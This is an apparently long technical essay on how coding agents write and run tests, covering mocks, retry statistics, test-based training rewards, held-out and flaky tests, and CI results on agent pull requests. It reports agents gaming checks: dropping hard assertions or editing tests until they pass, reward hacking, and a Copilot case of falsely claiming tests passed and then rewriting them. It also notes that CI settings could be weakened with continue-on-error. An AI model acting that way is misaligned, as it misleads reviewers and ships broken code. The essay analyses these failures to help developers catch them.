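def charge(bank, card, amount):
    ok = False
    for attempt in range(3):
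        try:
            ok = bank.authorize(card, amount)   # should return here
        except TimeoutError:
            pass
    return ok

def test_charge_after_timeout():
    bank = Mock()
    bank.authorize.side_effect = [TimeoutError, True, True]
    assert charge(bank, "card-001", 150) is True
    assert bank.authorize.call_count == 2
```

The `side_effect` line makes the mock time out on the first call and accept the payment on the next two. The function returns the right answer, so the first assertion passes. But the function requests the payment again after the second call succeeds, and only the second assertion, which counts the calls, catches this. If an agent sets up the mock but leaves out the second assertion, the test passes even though the bank may charge the customer twice.

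Hora and Robbes found that, among commits that touched tests, 36% of agents' commits added a mock, compared with 26% of non-agent commits. They counted a commit as adding a mock if it introduced a new name containing a word such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". They checked 100 of these commits by hand and confirmed that 94 did add mocks.

Much of the ten-point gap seems to come from differences between projects. Agents were also compared with other contributors to the same repository. In the 282 repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the median share was 27% for agents and 24% for others, a negligible effect. In the 179 repositories with more agent commits, the medians were 36% and 28%, a small effect. The comparison doesn't adjust for commit size, and large commits are more likely to contain at least one mock. Agents probably do use mocks somewhat more than people do, but counting names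 can't show whether they use them too much, because that depends on which components the mocks replace.

Ning and colleagues tested how well language models and coding agents write mocks. They took 165 sets of tests for real Java and Python projects and removed the mock objects, the stubs (the responses the mocks give, such as the timeout above) and the assertions about how the program uses the mocks. Six language models and three coding agents then had to fill in the missing parts. The models answered once without running anything, while the agents could run the tests and revise. The last three columns in the table measure agreement with the original versions, where 100 is a perfect match.

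| | Test cases that pass | Mock objects | Stubs | Assertions about mocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java, models | 56.2% | 77.7 | 62.4 | 61.6 |
| Java, agents | 81.0% | 83.6 | 68.8 | 62.4 |
| Python, models | 87.2% | 84.1 | 67.6 | 72.4 |
| Python, agents | 86.0% | 82.2 | 49.5 | 44.6 |

The agents were good at identifying which components to replace, but much worse at deciding how the replacements should behave and what to check. Because they could run the tests, the agents produced far more passing tests in Java than the models did, but the agents' assertions matched the originals hardly any better. In Python, the agents' tests passed about as often as the models' tests and matched the originals much less.

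An agent that revises a test until it passes can get there by leaving out a difficult assertion. That might explain the Python figures, but the agents also had only five minutes per task. All three used the same model, so the averages compare different models as well as different ways of working.

The matching is also strict. A mock that returns a different customer name from the original may work just as well, so a score of 44.6 doesn't mean that more than half of the assertions were useless. Ning and colleagues therefore also planted faults in how the code used its components, such as a repeated or missing call. The agents' tests were not consistently better than the models' at detecting these faults. For a reviewer, a passing test with mocks is mainly evidence that the mocks and the code are consistent with each other.

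### Writing the test first

Many programmers write a test before the code, watch it fail, and then write code until it passes. When an agent is told to do the same, the failing run shows that the test can fail, and the agent can't copy the expected value from a fix that doesn't exist yet. It can still copy the old, wrong value, but then the test would pass before the fix was written, revealing the mistake.

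Writing the test before the code doesn't prevent the same misreading from affecting both. An agent that thinks the discount doesn't count towards the threshold will make that mistake in the test and the code, whichever it writes first. The agent may also rewrite the test when its patch fails, so *ExecCritic* freezes the test, but a wrong test then stays wrong for the whole task. Other systems let the agent revise the test as it learns more, at the risk that it changes the test to suit its patch.

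The experiments so far don't isolate the effect of writing tests before the code rather than after it. The prompts used by Chen and colleagues asked for a new test file without specifying when to write it. In *ExecCritic*, the test agent never sees a patch before writing its test, and no condition lets it see one for comparison. The results do suggest that a strict test-first rule could hurt a weak model, since tests that qualified by failing on the old code still lowered its solved rate.

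Kuang and colleagues had an agent first write a detailed statement of requirements, including how to tell that the fix works. The system uses that statement to produce a patch and ten test scripts. It accepts the patch if all ten pass, and otherwise revises the statement and tries again. With the model DeepSeek-V3.2, the system solved 46 of 100 tasks from Verified, compared with 35 for the best of the other systems.

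Much of the gain may come from producing more patches that can be applied, rather than from settling the requirements first. The system produced a patch that could be applied to the code without errors in 83 of the 100 tasks, compared with 61 for Trae-agent, one of the two systems that solved 35. Among the patches that could be applied, the success rates were nearly the same, at 55% for the system and 57% for Trae-agent. The patch and the tests also come from the same statement, so misreading it would still affect both.

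Telling an agent to write the test first therefore takes little effort, and it is probably sensible for a bug with a clear description, where a capable model can work out the right answer before it changes the code. For a vague request, getting the test's expected value right matters more than writing the test first. A person who reads `assert delivery_fee(60, discount=20) == 0` before the agent starts on the code can spot a misunderstanding in seconds.

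## When passing the tests becomes the goal

Suppose the shop's delivery function has only two tests, which require free delivery for orders of 50 and 80. If a programmer reads the rule, changes `>` to `>=` and sees both tests pass, the bug is probably fixed. A program that tries random edits until both tests pass might remove the delivery fee altogether, because a function that always returns 0 also passes. The same test results are much weaker evidence that the random edit is correct, since the search would have stopped at any edit that passed.

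### Program repair before language models

Early tools for automated program repair worked much like that random search. They generated many small edits to a faulty program and accepted any version that passed the test suite. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches reported for three such tools, GenProg, RSRepair and AE. Most of the patches gave wrong outputs even for the inputs in the test suite, and had counted as successes only because of errors in the evaluation. The overwhelming majority of the patches were wrong, and each amounted to a single edit that deleted functionality. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, which can only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as the earlier tools.

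In the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues pointed out in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* that researchers had been judging patches with the same tests the tools used to produce them. This can't reveal overfitting, where a patch fits those tests but fails on other inputs. Using a separate test suite, Smith and colleagues found that on programs that already passed most of their tests, the tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them. They also found that the tools did no worse than novice programmers, who overfitted too.

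Adding tests doesn't always lead a repair tool to a correct patch. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) evaluated automatically generated tests on 224 bugs from Defects4J. The extra tests could change which patch a tool produced, but they weren't effective at turning wrong patches into correct ones. Even when extra tests rule out a wrong patch, the tool must still be able to find a correct one.

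### The chance that an accepted change is correct

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a task is correct, a the false alarm rate and m the miss rate. An attempt can end in four ways:

| | Tests pass | Tests fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct attempt** | p(1 − a) | pa |
| **Wrong attempt** | (1 − p)m | (1 − p)(1 − m) |

An agent that retries until the tests pass throws away everything in the right-hand column. The chance that the change it accepts is correct is therefore the top left cell divided by the sum of the left-hand column:

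P(correct | accepted) = p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)m)

With a false alarm rate of 0.05 and a miss rate of 0.5, this gives 0.57/(0.57 + 0.20) = 0.74 for a fairly easy task with p = 0.6. For a hard task with p = 0.1, it gives 0.095/(0.095 + 0.45) = 0.17.

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. If each attempt has the same chances as the one before, more retries make it more likely that some change passes, but not that the passing change is correct. If s is the sum of the left-hand column, the chance that the agent has accepted a correct change within N attempts is the fraction above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same result for a system that picks at random among passing candidates, and calls the limit a precision ceiling.

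The table applies this to 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones.

| Attempts allowed | Easy: correct | Easy: wrong | Easy: nothing passes | Hard: correct | Hard: wrong | Hard: nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.0 | 20.0 | 23.0 | 9.5 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| 3 | 73.1 | 25.7 | 1.2 | 15.8 | 74.8 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 74.0 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 17.4 | 82.5 | 0.0 |

On the hard tasks, allowing ten attempts instead of one adds about 8 correct changes and 38 wrong ones. Nearly half of these tasks end in a failure that a developer can see when the agent gets one attempt, but almost all end with passing tests when it gets ten.

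The number of attempts also matters when a backlog contains both easy and hard tasks. The agent finishes most of the easy tasks in the early attempts, so hard tasks make up a growing share of what is left. If the backlog is split evenly, 51% of the changes that pass on the first attempt are correct, compared with 32% on the third and 22% on the fifth. A reviewer should therefore trust a pass on the fifth attempt less than a pass on the first, even though the tests are the same.

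Catching more wrong changes helps much more than reducing false alarms. Lowering the miss rate from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the hard-task figure from 17% to 51%, while removing every false alarm raises it only to 18%. The exception is a test that rejects every correct change, because then only wrong changes can pass.

A real agent usually reads the failure before it tries again, so its attempts aren't independent. If the feedback raises p from 0.1 to 0.3, the chance that an accepted hard change is correct rises to 45%. But the feedback can also lead the agent to fix the code only for the inputs the tests use, which raises the miss rate. The formula doesn't show which effect is larger.

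### Experiments with repeated attempts

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested the idea on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises. Each exercise has a small original test suite and a larger one that other researchers added later. The study accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used the larger suite to judge whether they were correct. It collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval exercise from each model and 50 per MBPP exercise to estimate the result of unlimited retries. Accepted programs from weaker models were more often wrong. Several weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many times they retried.

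They then gave 1 point for each correct program accepted and subtracted between 0 and 8 points for each wrong one. With a 4-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even though the calculation treated computing as free. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

Their figures for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, show why. They treated 58% of the HumanEval exercises as easy, with a success rate of 87%, and 42% as hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests accepted every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. By the retry formula, 96% of the accepted programs are correct on easy exercises and 37% on hard ones. If an accepted program scores 1 point when correct and −1 when wrong, each further attempt at a hard exercise loses about 0.09 points on average (0.13 − 0.87 × 0.25).

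Iyengar repeated part of this work with 17 models and found that the miss rate depends on which model writes the code. On HumanEval, the original tests missed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is consistent with the finding that weaker models' accepted programs are more often wrong, because a strong model makes far fewer wrong attempts. For example, if the weak model succeeded 10% of the time and the strong one 85%, and the tests accepted every correct program, then 88% of the weak model's accepted programs would be correct, compared with 95% of the strong model's. A team that measured its tests' miss rate with an older model should still expect a higher rate after upgrading.

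These exercises are only a few lines long, and the models were never told why an attempt had failed. There is less evidence on coding agents, and most of it concerns checkers that don't run tests. Iyengar used a language model to estimate whether each patch was right in 22 recorded attempts by an open agent at each of 492 SWE-bench Verified issues. When the agent had only one attempt per issue, discarding patches that scored below 0.5 lowered the solved rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected correct patches. Strict checking became worthwhile only when the agent had about four or more attempts per issue.

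*SWE-World* (2026) ranked up to eight attempts by one agent at each Verified issue and submitted the best. With its own checker, a model that predicts the test report, the solved rate rose from 55.0% for one attempt to 68.2% for eight. Two older checkers reached only 59.4% and 59.6%, and one of them stopped improving after about five attempts. Extra attempts can help agents, but with a weak checker most of the benefit comes from the first few. Both experiments grade with the benchmark's own tests, so a wrong patch that passes them still counts as a success.

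### Test results as a training reward

Retrying only selects among a model's attempts, while reinforcement learning changes the model so that it produces more of whatever passed. A common method, GRPO, gives the model several attempts at each task and compares their rewards. If all the attempts pass or all fail, the model learns nothing from that task.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited the rewards in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built in much the same way as SWE-bench. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol looked for assertions that might reject a correct fix. For each suspect assertion, the models wrote a different fix that followed the issue and ran the tests on it. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected a reasonable fix.

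Some wrong patches also passed the tests. Of 1,854 distinct passing patches, 26.1% broke something that worked both in the original code and with the reference patch, somewhat more than the 19.8% that Yu and colleagues rejected on Verified. When two of the researchers checked 15 of these patches without seeing the verdicts, one judged 10 wrong and the other 12, so the 26.1% may include some correct patches. But the method can't detect a patch that fixes only part of the reported problem.

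In one task from the data library pandas, the model has to add a warning for when a program passes JSON text directly to a function. The issue doesn't give the wording, but the hidden test requires the exact sentence the project's developers wrote. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. The two that reproduced the developers' sentence passed, and four others failed only because of the wording. The reward in that group taught the model to reproduce the developers' wording, which has nothing to do with fixing the issue well.

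Developers of training data often filter out the tasks that a model never solves. In the sample that Zhang and colleagues used for training, 74% of those tasks were faulty, meaning they had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks the model sometimes solved. But nearly all attempts at the faulty tasks it never solved failed alike, so those tasks supplied only 0.9% of the groups of attempts it could learn from. The faulty tasks it sometimes solved supplied 19.5%, and the filter keeps all of them.

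To measure the effect on training, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on sets of 512 tasks of similar difficulty, with three runs per set:

| Training tasks | Solved, 397 Verified tasks | Solved, SWE-Bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

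The audit seems to have helped. Averaged over both benchmarks, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on the original tasks, though the gains of the two groups overlap on each benchmark separately.

The extra tests had no detectable effect on these scores. They covered 143 of the 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the wrong patches that had passed. Training with them barely taught the model to avoid the errors they penalized. Even on those 143 tasks, it passed the extra tests only 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points more often, in the two runs checked, than the model trained without them.

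Overfitting didn't visibly grow either. When the model trained without the extra tests, about 19% of its passing patches on those tasks would have failed them, and that share held throughout the run. This is mildly reassuring, but the runs lasted only 80 training steps, and the measure includes only errors that the extra tests can catch. Benchmark scores can't reliably reveal the other errors, because the benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches.

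### Gaps between visible and held-out tests

The clearest measurements of overfitting in agents' finished work come from larger programs. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents work from written specifications to build 30 systems, ranging from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents can run a visible test suite that checks features one at a time. A held-out suite tests the same features in combination, as they would be used in practice. The reference program for each task passes both suites.

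Nearly all the agents passed almost every visible test, but their held-out results varied widely. Claude Code's held-out pass rate was 43 to 48 points below its visible one, depending on how the researchers organized its repeated attempts. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those with more than 25,000. But program size explains only about a fifth of the variation. Some small programs have features that interact in difficult ways, and some large ones divide easily into separate parts.

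In one database program, the code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups passed every visible test, but none of those tests required the features to work together. The grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table, so a query that combined the features failed. The program passed only 35% of the held-out tests.

More attempts didn't reliably close the gap, and in some settings it widened. Adding combined-feature tests to the visible suite cut the gap from 35 points to 9 for the database task but increased it by 25 points for a C compiler. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such tests help when the agent can do the work but lacks the feedback, and may widen the gap when the combinations are hard to get right.

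*SpecBench* calls the whole gap between visible and held-out test scores reward hacking, which is too strong. The held-out tests are probably harder, so an agent that had never seen the visible tests might also do worse on them. A comparison with agents working from the specification alone would show how much of the gap comes from difficulty and how much from overfitting. *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't enough to establish reward hacking. Agents do sometimes deliberately evade tests instead of doing the task, but this was rare in *SpecBench* compared with ordinary failures to make the parts of a program work together.

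For a developer, the gap matters whatever its cause, because the visible tests pass on a program that doesn't work.

### Held-out tests

A team can keep some tests away from the agent, run them once on the finished change and use the result only to estimate how many errors the visible tests miss. The held-out tests stop being useful for this estimate if the team sends back each change that fails them and accepts the first one that passes. They now help decide which change is accepted, so the retry formula applies to both sets of tests together. Suppose the held-out tests catch 60% of the wrong changes that pass the visible ones. The miss rate falls from 0.5 with the visible tests alone to 0.2 with both sets, and the chance that an accepted hard change is correct rises from 17% to 35%. Most accepted hard changes are still wrong, and the team has no unused tests left to measure how many.

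Hidden tests can also contain mistakes that go unnoticed for a long time, because the agent can't see the tests to report problems. An audit in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) found 28 defects in one hidden suite. Of these, 24 caused it to reject correct work and two caused it to accept incorrect work. Teams can check a suite by running a reference solution through it, but this shows only that the solution passes the cases the suite covers. A second correct solution, written differently, is a better check for tests that reject correct work.

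### Locked tests and reviewed changes

An agent that can edit the tests can make a failing test pass by changing it, perhaps because it believes the test is out of date. To prevent this, a team can run each change against a clean copy of the tests that the agent can't modify, as *ExecCritic* does with its frozen tests. The copy should include the settings and helper files that the tests depend on.

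Locking a test doesn't lower its miss rate, and a permanent lock interferes with legitimate work. If the shop raises its free-delivery threshold to 60, a locked test that requires free delivery at 50 will reject every correct change. An agent that retries until the test passes can then submit only an incorrect change.

The alternative is to let agents propose changes to tests but require a person to approve each one. The reviewer can run the old tests on the new code and check that every failure, including failures of tests the agent has deleted or disabled, matches a change in behaviour that the task asked for. For example, a task to speed up the checkout should not change the expected delivery fee from 0 to 5.

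The reviewer still has to know the rule to tell whether a changed test is correct. In the earlier invoice example, the old test expected the wrong total of 55, and an agent that changed it to 50 would be right. A wrong change from 50 to 55 would look just as tidy in the pull request. Review also takes time, and a reviewer with 200 changed expected values to check will probably check a few and approve the rest.

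## Continuous integration as a check on agents' pull requests

An agent chooses which tests to run in its own workspace, and it may choose badly or stop too early. A CI service runs tests according to fixed rules on a clean machine, regardless of what the agent has already checked. The agent can use the result only if it receives it, and on many projects the result goes to a person instead.

### From push to merge

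Suppose an agent changes `>` to `>=` in the shop's delivery function and pushes the change (uploads it to the shared repository). The table shows a typical set of stages the change then goes through. The waiting times are rough guesses for a medium-sized project, except for the figure in the last row, which comes from Google.

| Stage | What it can catch | Wait | Who gets the result |
|---|---|---|---|
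| Agent's own tests, before the push | Whatever the agent decides to test | Seconds to minutes | Agent |
| Build | Code that doesn't compile, missing files or libraries | Minutes | Person, and the agent if someone passes it on |
| Static checks, which read the code without running it | Type errors, bad formatting, forbidden imports | Minutes | Same as for the build |
| Selected tests | Regressions close to the change | Minutes | Same as for the build |
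| Full suite | Regressions elsewhere in the project | Up to hours | Same as for the build |
| Merge check | Clashes with other recent changes | One more test run | Person who merges |
| Later runs on the main version | Failures that the earlier stages skipped | 1 to 2 hours | Developer, or an automatic rollback |

CI often doesn't run on changes from GitHub's own agent, Copilot, until a person clicks a button to approve it. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that this is because the site treats Copilot like an outside contributor. The approval step protects passwords and other secrets that a CI run may have access to. GitHub acknowledges that the wait slows feedback, and since March 2026 administrators have been able to turn the approval step off.

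If the run then fails, Copilot may not act on the failure. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025), it responds to comments on a pull request only when someone with write access mentions it by name. A failure may therefore wait until somebody reads it. GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026) gives the example comment "@copilot Fix the failing tests". Copilot then tests its repair in its own environment before pushing again.

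Until June 2026, pull requests from the `github-actions` bot could not trigger CI runs. GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026) says that projects could accidentally merge them untested.

Agents make simple mistakes that the build and static checks can catch. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents repaired pull requests that contained planted rule violations, such as an import from one layer of a program into another. Some agents worked without a compiler, and 14% of the Rust repairs didn't compile because they called functions that don't exist or broke Rust's thread-safety rules. Giving the agents findings from an external check raised the share of violations they repaired by 43 percentage points for Claude Haiku, 45 for Sonnet and 48 for Fable. The study used only 25 faulty pull requests, so the margins of error are up to 20 points either way, but even the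 low end is a large effect. The improvement makes sense because a project's private import rules are hard to guess.

The merge check catches changes that pass their tests individually but break the code when combined. Suppose one agent renames `delivery_fee` to `shipping_fee` and updates every call, while another adds a page that calls `delivery_fee`. Both pull requests pass because both agents started from the same old version, but once both are merged, the new page crashes. A merge queue prevents this by testing each change on top of the ones ahead of it before merging, which requires more test runs. Projects where many agents work in parallel probably need it most.

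### Which tests to run

Ideally, every test that a change could affect would run before the merge. *What Breaks Google?* says this isn't feasible in Google's shared repository because of the delay and the computing resources required. According to old slides from Google, the median change affected 38 test targets (groups of tests that run as a unit), but one change in ten affected at least 2,604, and one in a hundred affected at least 55,730.

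The simplest way to select tests is by the dependencies between files. If the delivery function changes, the CI service runs the tests for that function and for everything that depends on it, such as the checkout and the invoices, and skips unrelated tests, such as those for login. This is safe as long as the list of dependencies is complete. If the list leaves out a settings file that contains the free-delivery threshold, an agent can change the threshold without triggering any delivery tests.

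Selecting tests by their dependencies alone still leaves Google with far too many to run, so it also predicts which ones are likely to fail. On its testing blog, Google (2018) describes the trade-off between sensitivity, the share of failing tests that the system runs, and specificity, the share of passing tests that it skips. Skipping more tests saves computing time but misses more failures, which surface only after the merge, when somebody has to find the cause and undo the change.

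Most test runs find nothing, so it is tempting to skip them. According to undated slides from Google, 96% of changes didn't alter any test's result, and only 1.23% of tests found a breakage in a month-long sample. But a test that finds nothing for a month may still be the only one that would catch a bug in the billing code.

*Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google finds failures that its limited pre-merge tests miss. Google periodically picks a recent version of the whole repository and runs all the tests affected by changes since the last cycle. A test broken by a change takes about one to two hours to fail in these runs. An automatic culprit finder then looks for the responsible change, and another system may undo it. In all, four hours or more can pass before the developer hears about the problem. By then a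 coding agent has usually finished its task, and other changes may depend on the faulty code.

To shorten the delay, Google added smaller cycles about every 20 minutes. A machine-learning model scores each target by how likely it is to have just broken, and the system runs the highest-scoring ones. Running a quarter of the targets this way caught 85% of the roughly 20,000 unique breakages in three months of production data. The median time to detect a newly broken target fell from 107 to 37 minutes. The other 15% of breakages go undetected until the next full cycle.

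A change that breaks many targets is easy to catch even without a good model. Running a random quarter of the targets would catch a change that breaks ten of them about 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰), but a change that breaks only one 25% of the time. Close to half of the faulty changes at Google broke only one target. Google limits automatic rollback to changes that break at least ten targets because its culprit finder is sometimes wrong. Those are about a quarter of faulty changes, and someone has to handle the rest.

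The test-selection model learns from failures in people's past changes, and agents may break different things. A team that starts using agents should therefore run the full suite on a sample of the agents' changes to check what the selection skips.

### Flaky tests

A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others although the code is the same. Timing, network access and random values are common causes. False failures can be frequent in a large suite even if each test rarely produces one.

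Suppose a project has 1,000 tests and each fails falsely in 0.05% of runs, or once in 2,000. The chance that a correct change passes all of them is 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%, so 39% of correct changes get at least one false failure. Now suppose that 200 of every 1,000 changes contain a defect that the suite detects, and the other 800 are correct:

| | Changes | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| With a detectable defect | 200 | 200 |
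| Correct | 800 | 315 |
| Total | 1,000 | 515 |

Only 200 of the 515 failed runs, again about 39%, signal a real defect, so an agent that treats every failure as its own mistake would usually be wrong.

The calculation assumes that false failures are independent. If one network fault makes 50 tests fail at once, the same number of false failures is concentrated in fewer runs, so fewer correct changes fail. False failures are still a real problem. In the month-long sample on its slides, Google attributed 84% of pass-to-fail switches to flaky tests.

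The usual remedy is to rerun the tests that failed and count only those that fail again. If the two runs are independent, a given test has a 0.0005² chance of failing falsely twice, so only about one correct change in 4,000 gets a false failure. But the cause often persists, for example when a server stays down for ten minutes. If a fifth of false failures repeat on the rerun, 9.5% of correct changes still fail, and about 72% of the remaining failures are real. A rerun can also reuse the earlier result. Kondareddy and colleagues note that Google's build system stores the results of build steps, including failed ones, so an immediate rerun just repeats a false build failure.

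Reruns can also hide real bugs. If an agent introduces a timing error that makes a test fail 30% of the time, a single run has a 30% chance of catching it. If the check fails only when the test fails twice in a row, that chance drops to 9%. If the error is missed and merged, the test becomes flaky in everyone else's runs.

The other remedy is quarantine, where known flaky tests still run but no longer block a merge. It works well when a few tests cause most of the false failures. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 tests each fail falsely in 1% of runs and the rest never do. About 39% of correct changes then get a false failure. Quarantining 40 of those tests lowers that to under 10%. But a bug that only those 40 tests can catch no longer blocks a merge, so somebody has to repair the tests and take them out of quarantine.

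A false failure can do more damage with an agent than with an experienced developer, who may recognise the test as unreliable and rerun it. Suppose a test for payment timeouts fails even though the code is correct, and someone tells the agent to fix it. The agent adds a retry to the payment code and pushes the change. The test passes, but it would have passed 1,999 times in 2,000 without the edit. The retry looks like a successful repair, but it may cause the shop to charge some customers twice.

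When a flaky test fails, running it on the old code misleads the agent, although this is normally a good way to find out whether an edit caused a failure. The test will almost certainly pass on the old code, which makes the edit look like the cause. The agent has to rerun the test several times on the new code before it changes anything. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents mistake a flaky failure for one caused by an edit.

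*How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) argues that a test's code often lacks the information needed to tell whether the test is flaky, and that shortcuts in popular benchmarks inflated the results of tools that claimed to detect flakiness from code. The paper suggests asking instead whether a particular observed failure is flaky, given the environment in which it happened. Flaky tests may also become more common as agents write more tests. In *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), a static analysis flagged agents' tests as possibly flaky at a rate of 0.435, compared with 0.301 for human-written tests.

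### CI results of agents' pull requests

Most of the evidence from real projects comes from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by coding agents. Its most-used part contains 33,596 pull requests by five agents in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. The data were collected in 2025, so newer agents may do better. The merge figures below come from *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026), and the CI figures come from *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026). The last column leaves out pull requests that changed the CI configuration.

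| Agent | Pull requests | Merged | CI runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | 64.1% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | 79.1% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | 72.4% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 81.3% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | 68.8% |

Codex had the lowest CI success rate but by far the highest merge rate. Devin had the highest CI success rate, but maintainers merged barely half of its pull requests. An agent's CI success rate is therefore a poor guide to how often maintainers merge its work.

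Across all agents, about 75% of CI runs succeeded. This rate doesn't measure the share of changes that were correct, because one pull request can trigger many runs, a run can fail because of formatting or a network fault, and Ghaleb's figures include cancelled runs. CI use was also uneven across agents. Codex submitted 65% of the pull requests but can't have contributed more than about 37% of the runs, given the overall success rate. Either its pull requests went to projects with little CI, or they needed fewer rounds of revision.

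*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) supports the idea that different agents work in different kinds of projects. In its sample of 11,048 closed pull requests, Copilot and Devin worked more often in repositories with heavy review procedures, while people more often merged changes from Codex and Cursor without any discussion. Differences in merge rates therefore reflect the projects as much as the agents.

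Ehsani and colleagues found that each additional failed check in the dataset was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge, after controlling for the size of the change and the amount of review. For a pull request that would otherwise have the average 71% chance of being merged, one failed check would correspond to a chance of about 68%, and five to about 53%.

Failing CI surely causes some rejections, but a decision to reject can also leave checks failing. The analysis used the checks on the last commit of each pull request. A maintainer who wants a change asks the agent to fix any failures, so the last commit passes, whereas failures stay in a pull request that nobody wants. The analysis also doesn't adjust for which agent or project was involved.

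Reading the discussions on unmerged pull requests gives a better idea of why they were rejected. Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 unmerged pull requests, of which 562 were still available, and attributed 99 rejections to CI or test failures. More than twice as many, 228, had received no meaningful human attention. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) found a similar share in 326 rejected bug fixes. Test failures explained 18.1% of them and build failures 2.1%, while 22.1% were redundant because another pull request had already solved the problem.

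In Alam and colleagues' sample, 50 of the 59 rejections for failing tests involved Codex. Their breakdown by agent should be read with some caution, because the reasons listed for Codex add up to 108, but the stated total is 91. A CI failure isn't always the agent's fault. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) includes cases where infrastructure problems kept a fix from being merged.

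### Merging without a passing run

CI stops a bad change only if people act on the result. For *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) collected their own set of agent pull requests and examined 6,337 that the same developer had both assigned to an agent and merged. They classed the 20% of developers most active in their projects as core and the rest as peripheral.

| | All checks passed | At least one didn't pass | No checks ran |
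|---|---|---|---|
| Core developers | 51.2% | 16.5% | 11.2% |
| Peripheral developers | 43.1% | 20.0% | 19.1% |

The rows add up to only 79% and 82%, and the paper doesn't explain the rest, so the exact shares are uncertain. But developers seem to have merged roughly one in three agent changes without a clean CI run.

In one example, a developer asked Copilot to migrate some user interface tests in Microsoft's Fluent UI project, and CI failed. The developer pointed this out, and Copilot replied that all tests were now passing, but CI failed again. After two more attempts and another complaint from the developer, Copilot changed the tests to match what the component did, and the run passed. The developer then merged the change with two integration checks still failing. Each time, the developer had to tell Copilot about the failure.

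Merging with a failed check can be reasonable, because the failure may have nothing to do with the change, as Cynthia and colleagues point out. A developer who sees several false failures a week also learns to ignore failures. In the example with 1,000 tests, most failed runs were false alarms, so a developer who merged anyway would usually be right but would also let real defects through.

### When agents edit the CI configuration

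CI settings are files in the repository, so an agent can change them. Ghaleb found that only 7,817 of 711,923 file changes (about 1.1%) affected CI configuration, spread over about 7% of the pull requests. Nearly all of these changes (96.8%) concerned GitHub Actions, GitHub's own CI service.

Maintainers merged 67.8% of the pull requests that changed CI settings and 71.8% of the others. This four-point difference mostly reflects which agents made the changes, rather than extra caution about CI settings. Codex has the highest merge rate and dominates the group without CI changes, which raises that group's average. Copilot's merge rate was 17.8 points higher when it changed CI settings and Devin's was 10.9 points higher, while Codex's was 5.9 points lower.

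CI runs succeeded about equally often with changes to the configuration (75.6%) and without them (74.9%). This evidence is too weak to support Ghaleb's conclusion that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their ordinary code. A change to the CI settings can also change what counts as success, and Ghaleb's data don't show whether the runs still checked the same things. For example, an agent could add `continue-on-error: true` to the step that runs the tests. GitHub Actions would then let the job pass even if every test failed, which would raise the success rate while removing the protection the tests provided.

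GitHub advises reviewers in its Copilot documentation to check changes to the folder that holds these files especially carefully, mainly because a CI run can expose secrets. The same care makes sense for protecting test quality, since a pull request that fixes the delivery fee has no obvious reason to change how the tests run.

### Maintaining a codebase through repeated CI rounds

Real projects go through CI hundreds of times, and a change that passes today can make tomorrow's change harder. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, built a benchmark to measure this. They took 100 pairs of versions from 68 Python projects, with an average of 233 days and 71 commits between the older and the newer version. The agents start from the older version and have up to 20 rounds to make it pass the newer version's tests. Each round has three steps:

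1. An outside program runs the tests on the current code.
2. An "architect" agent reads the failures and the code, and writes at most five requirements.
3. A "programmer" agent changes the code to meet them.

Neither agent may run tests itself. The programmer works from the requirements, though it can read the test files. This resembles a team where CI results go to a lead developer, who turns them into tasks.

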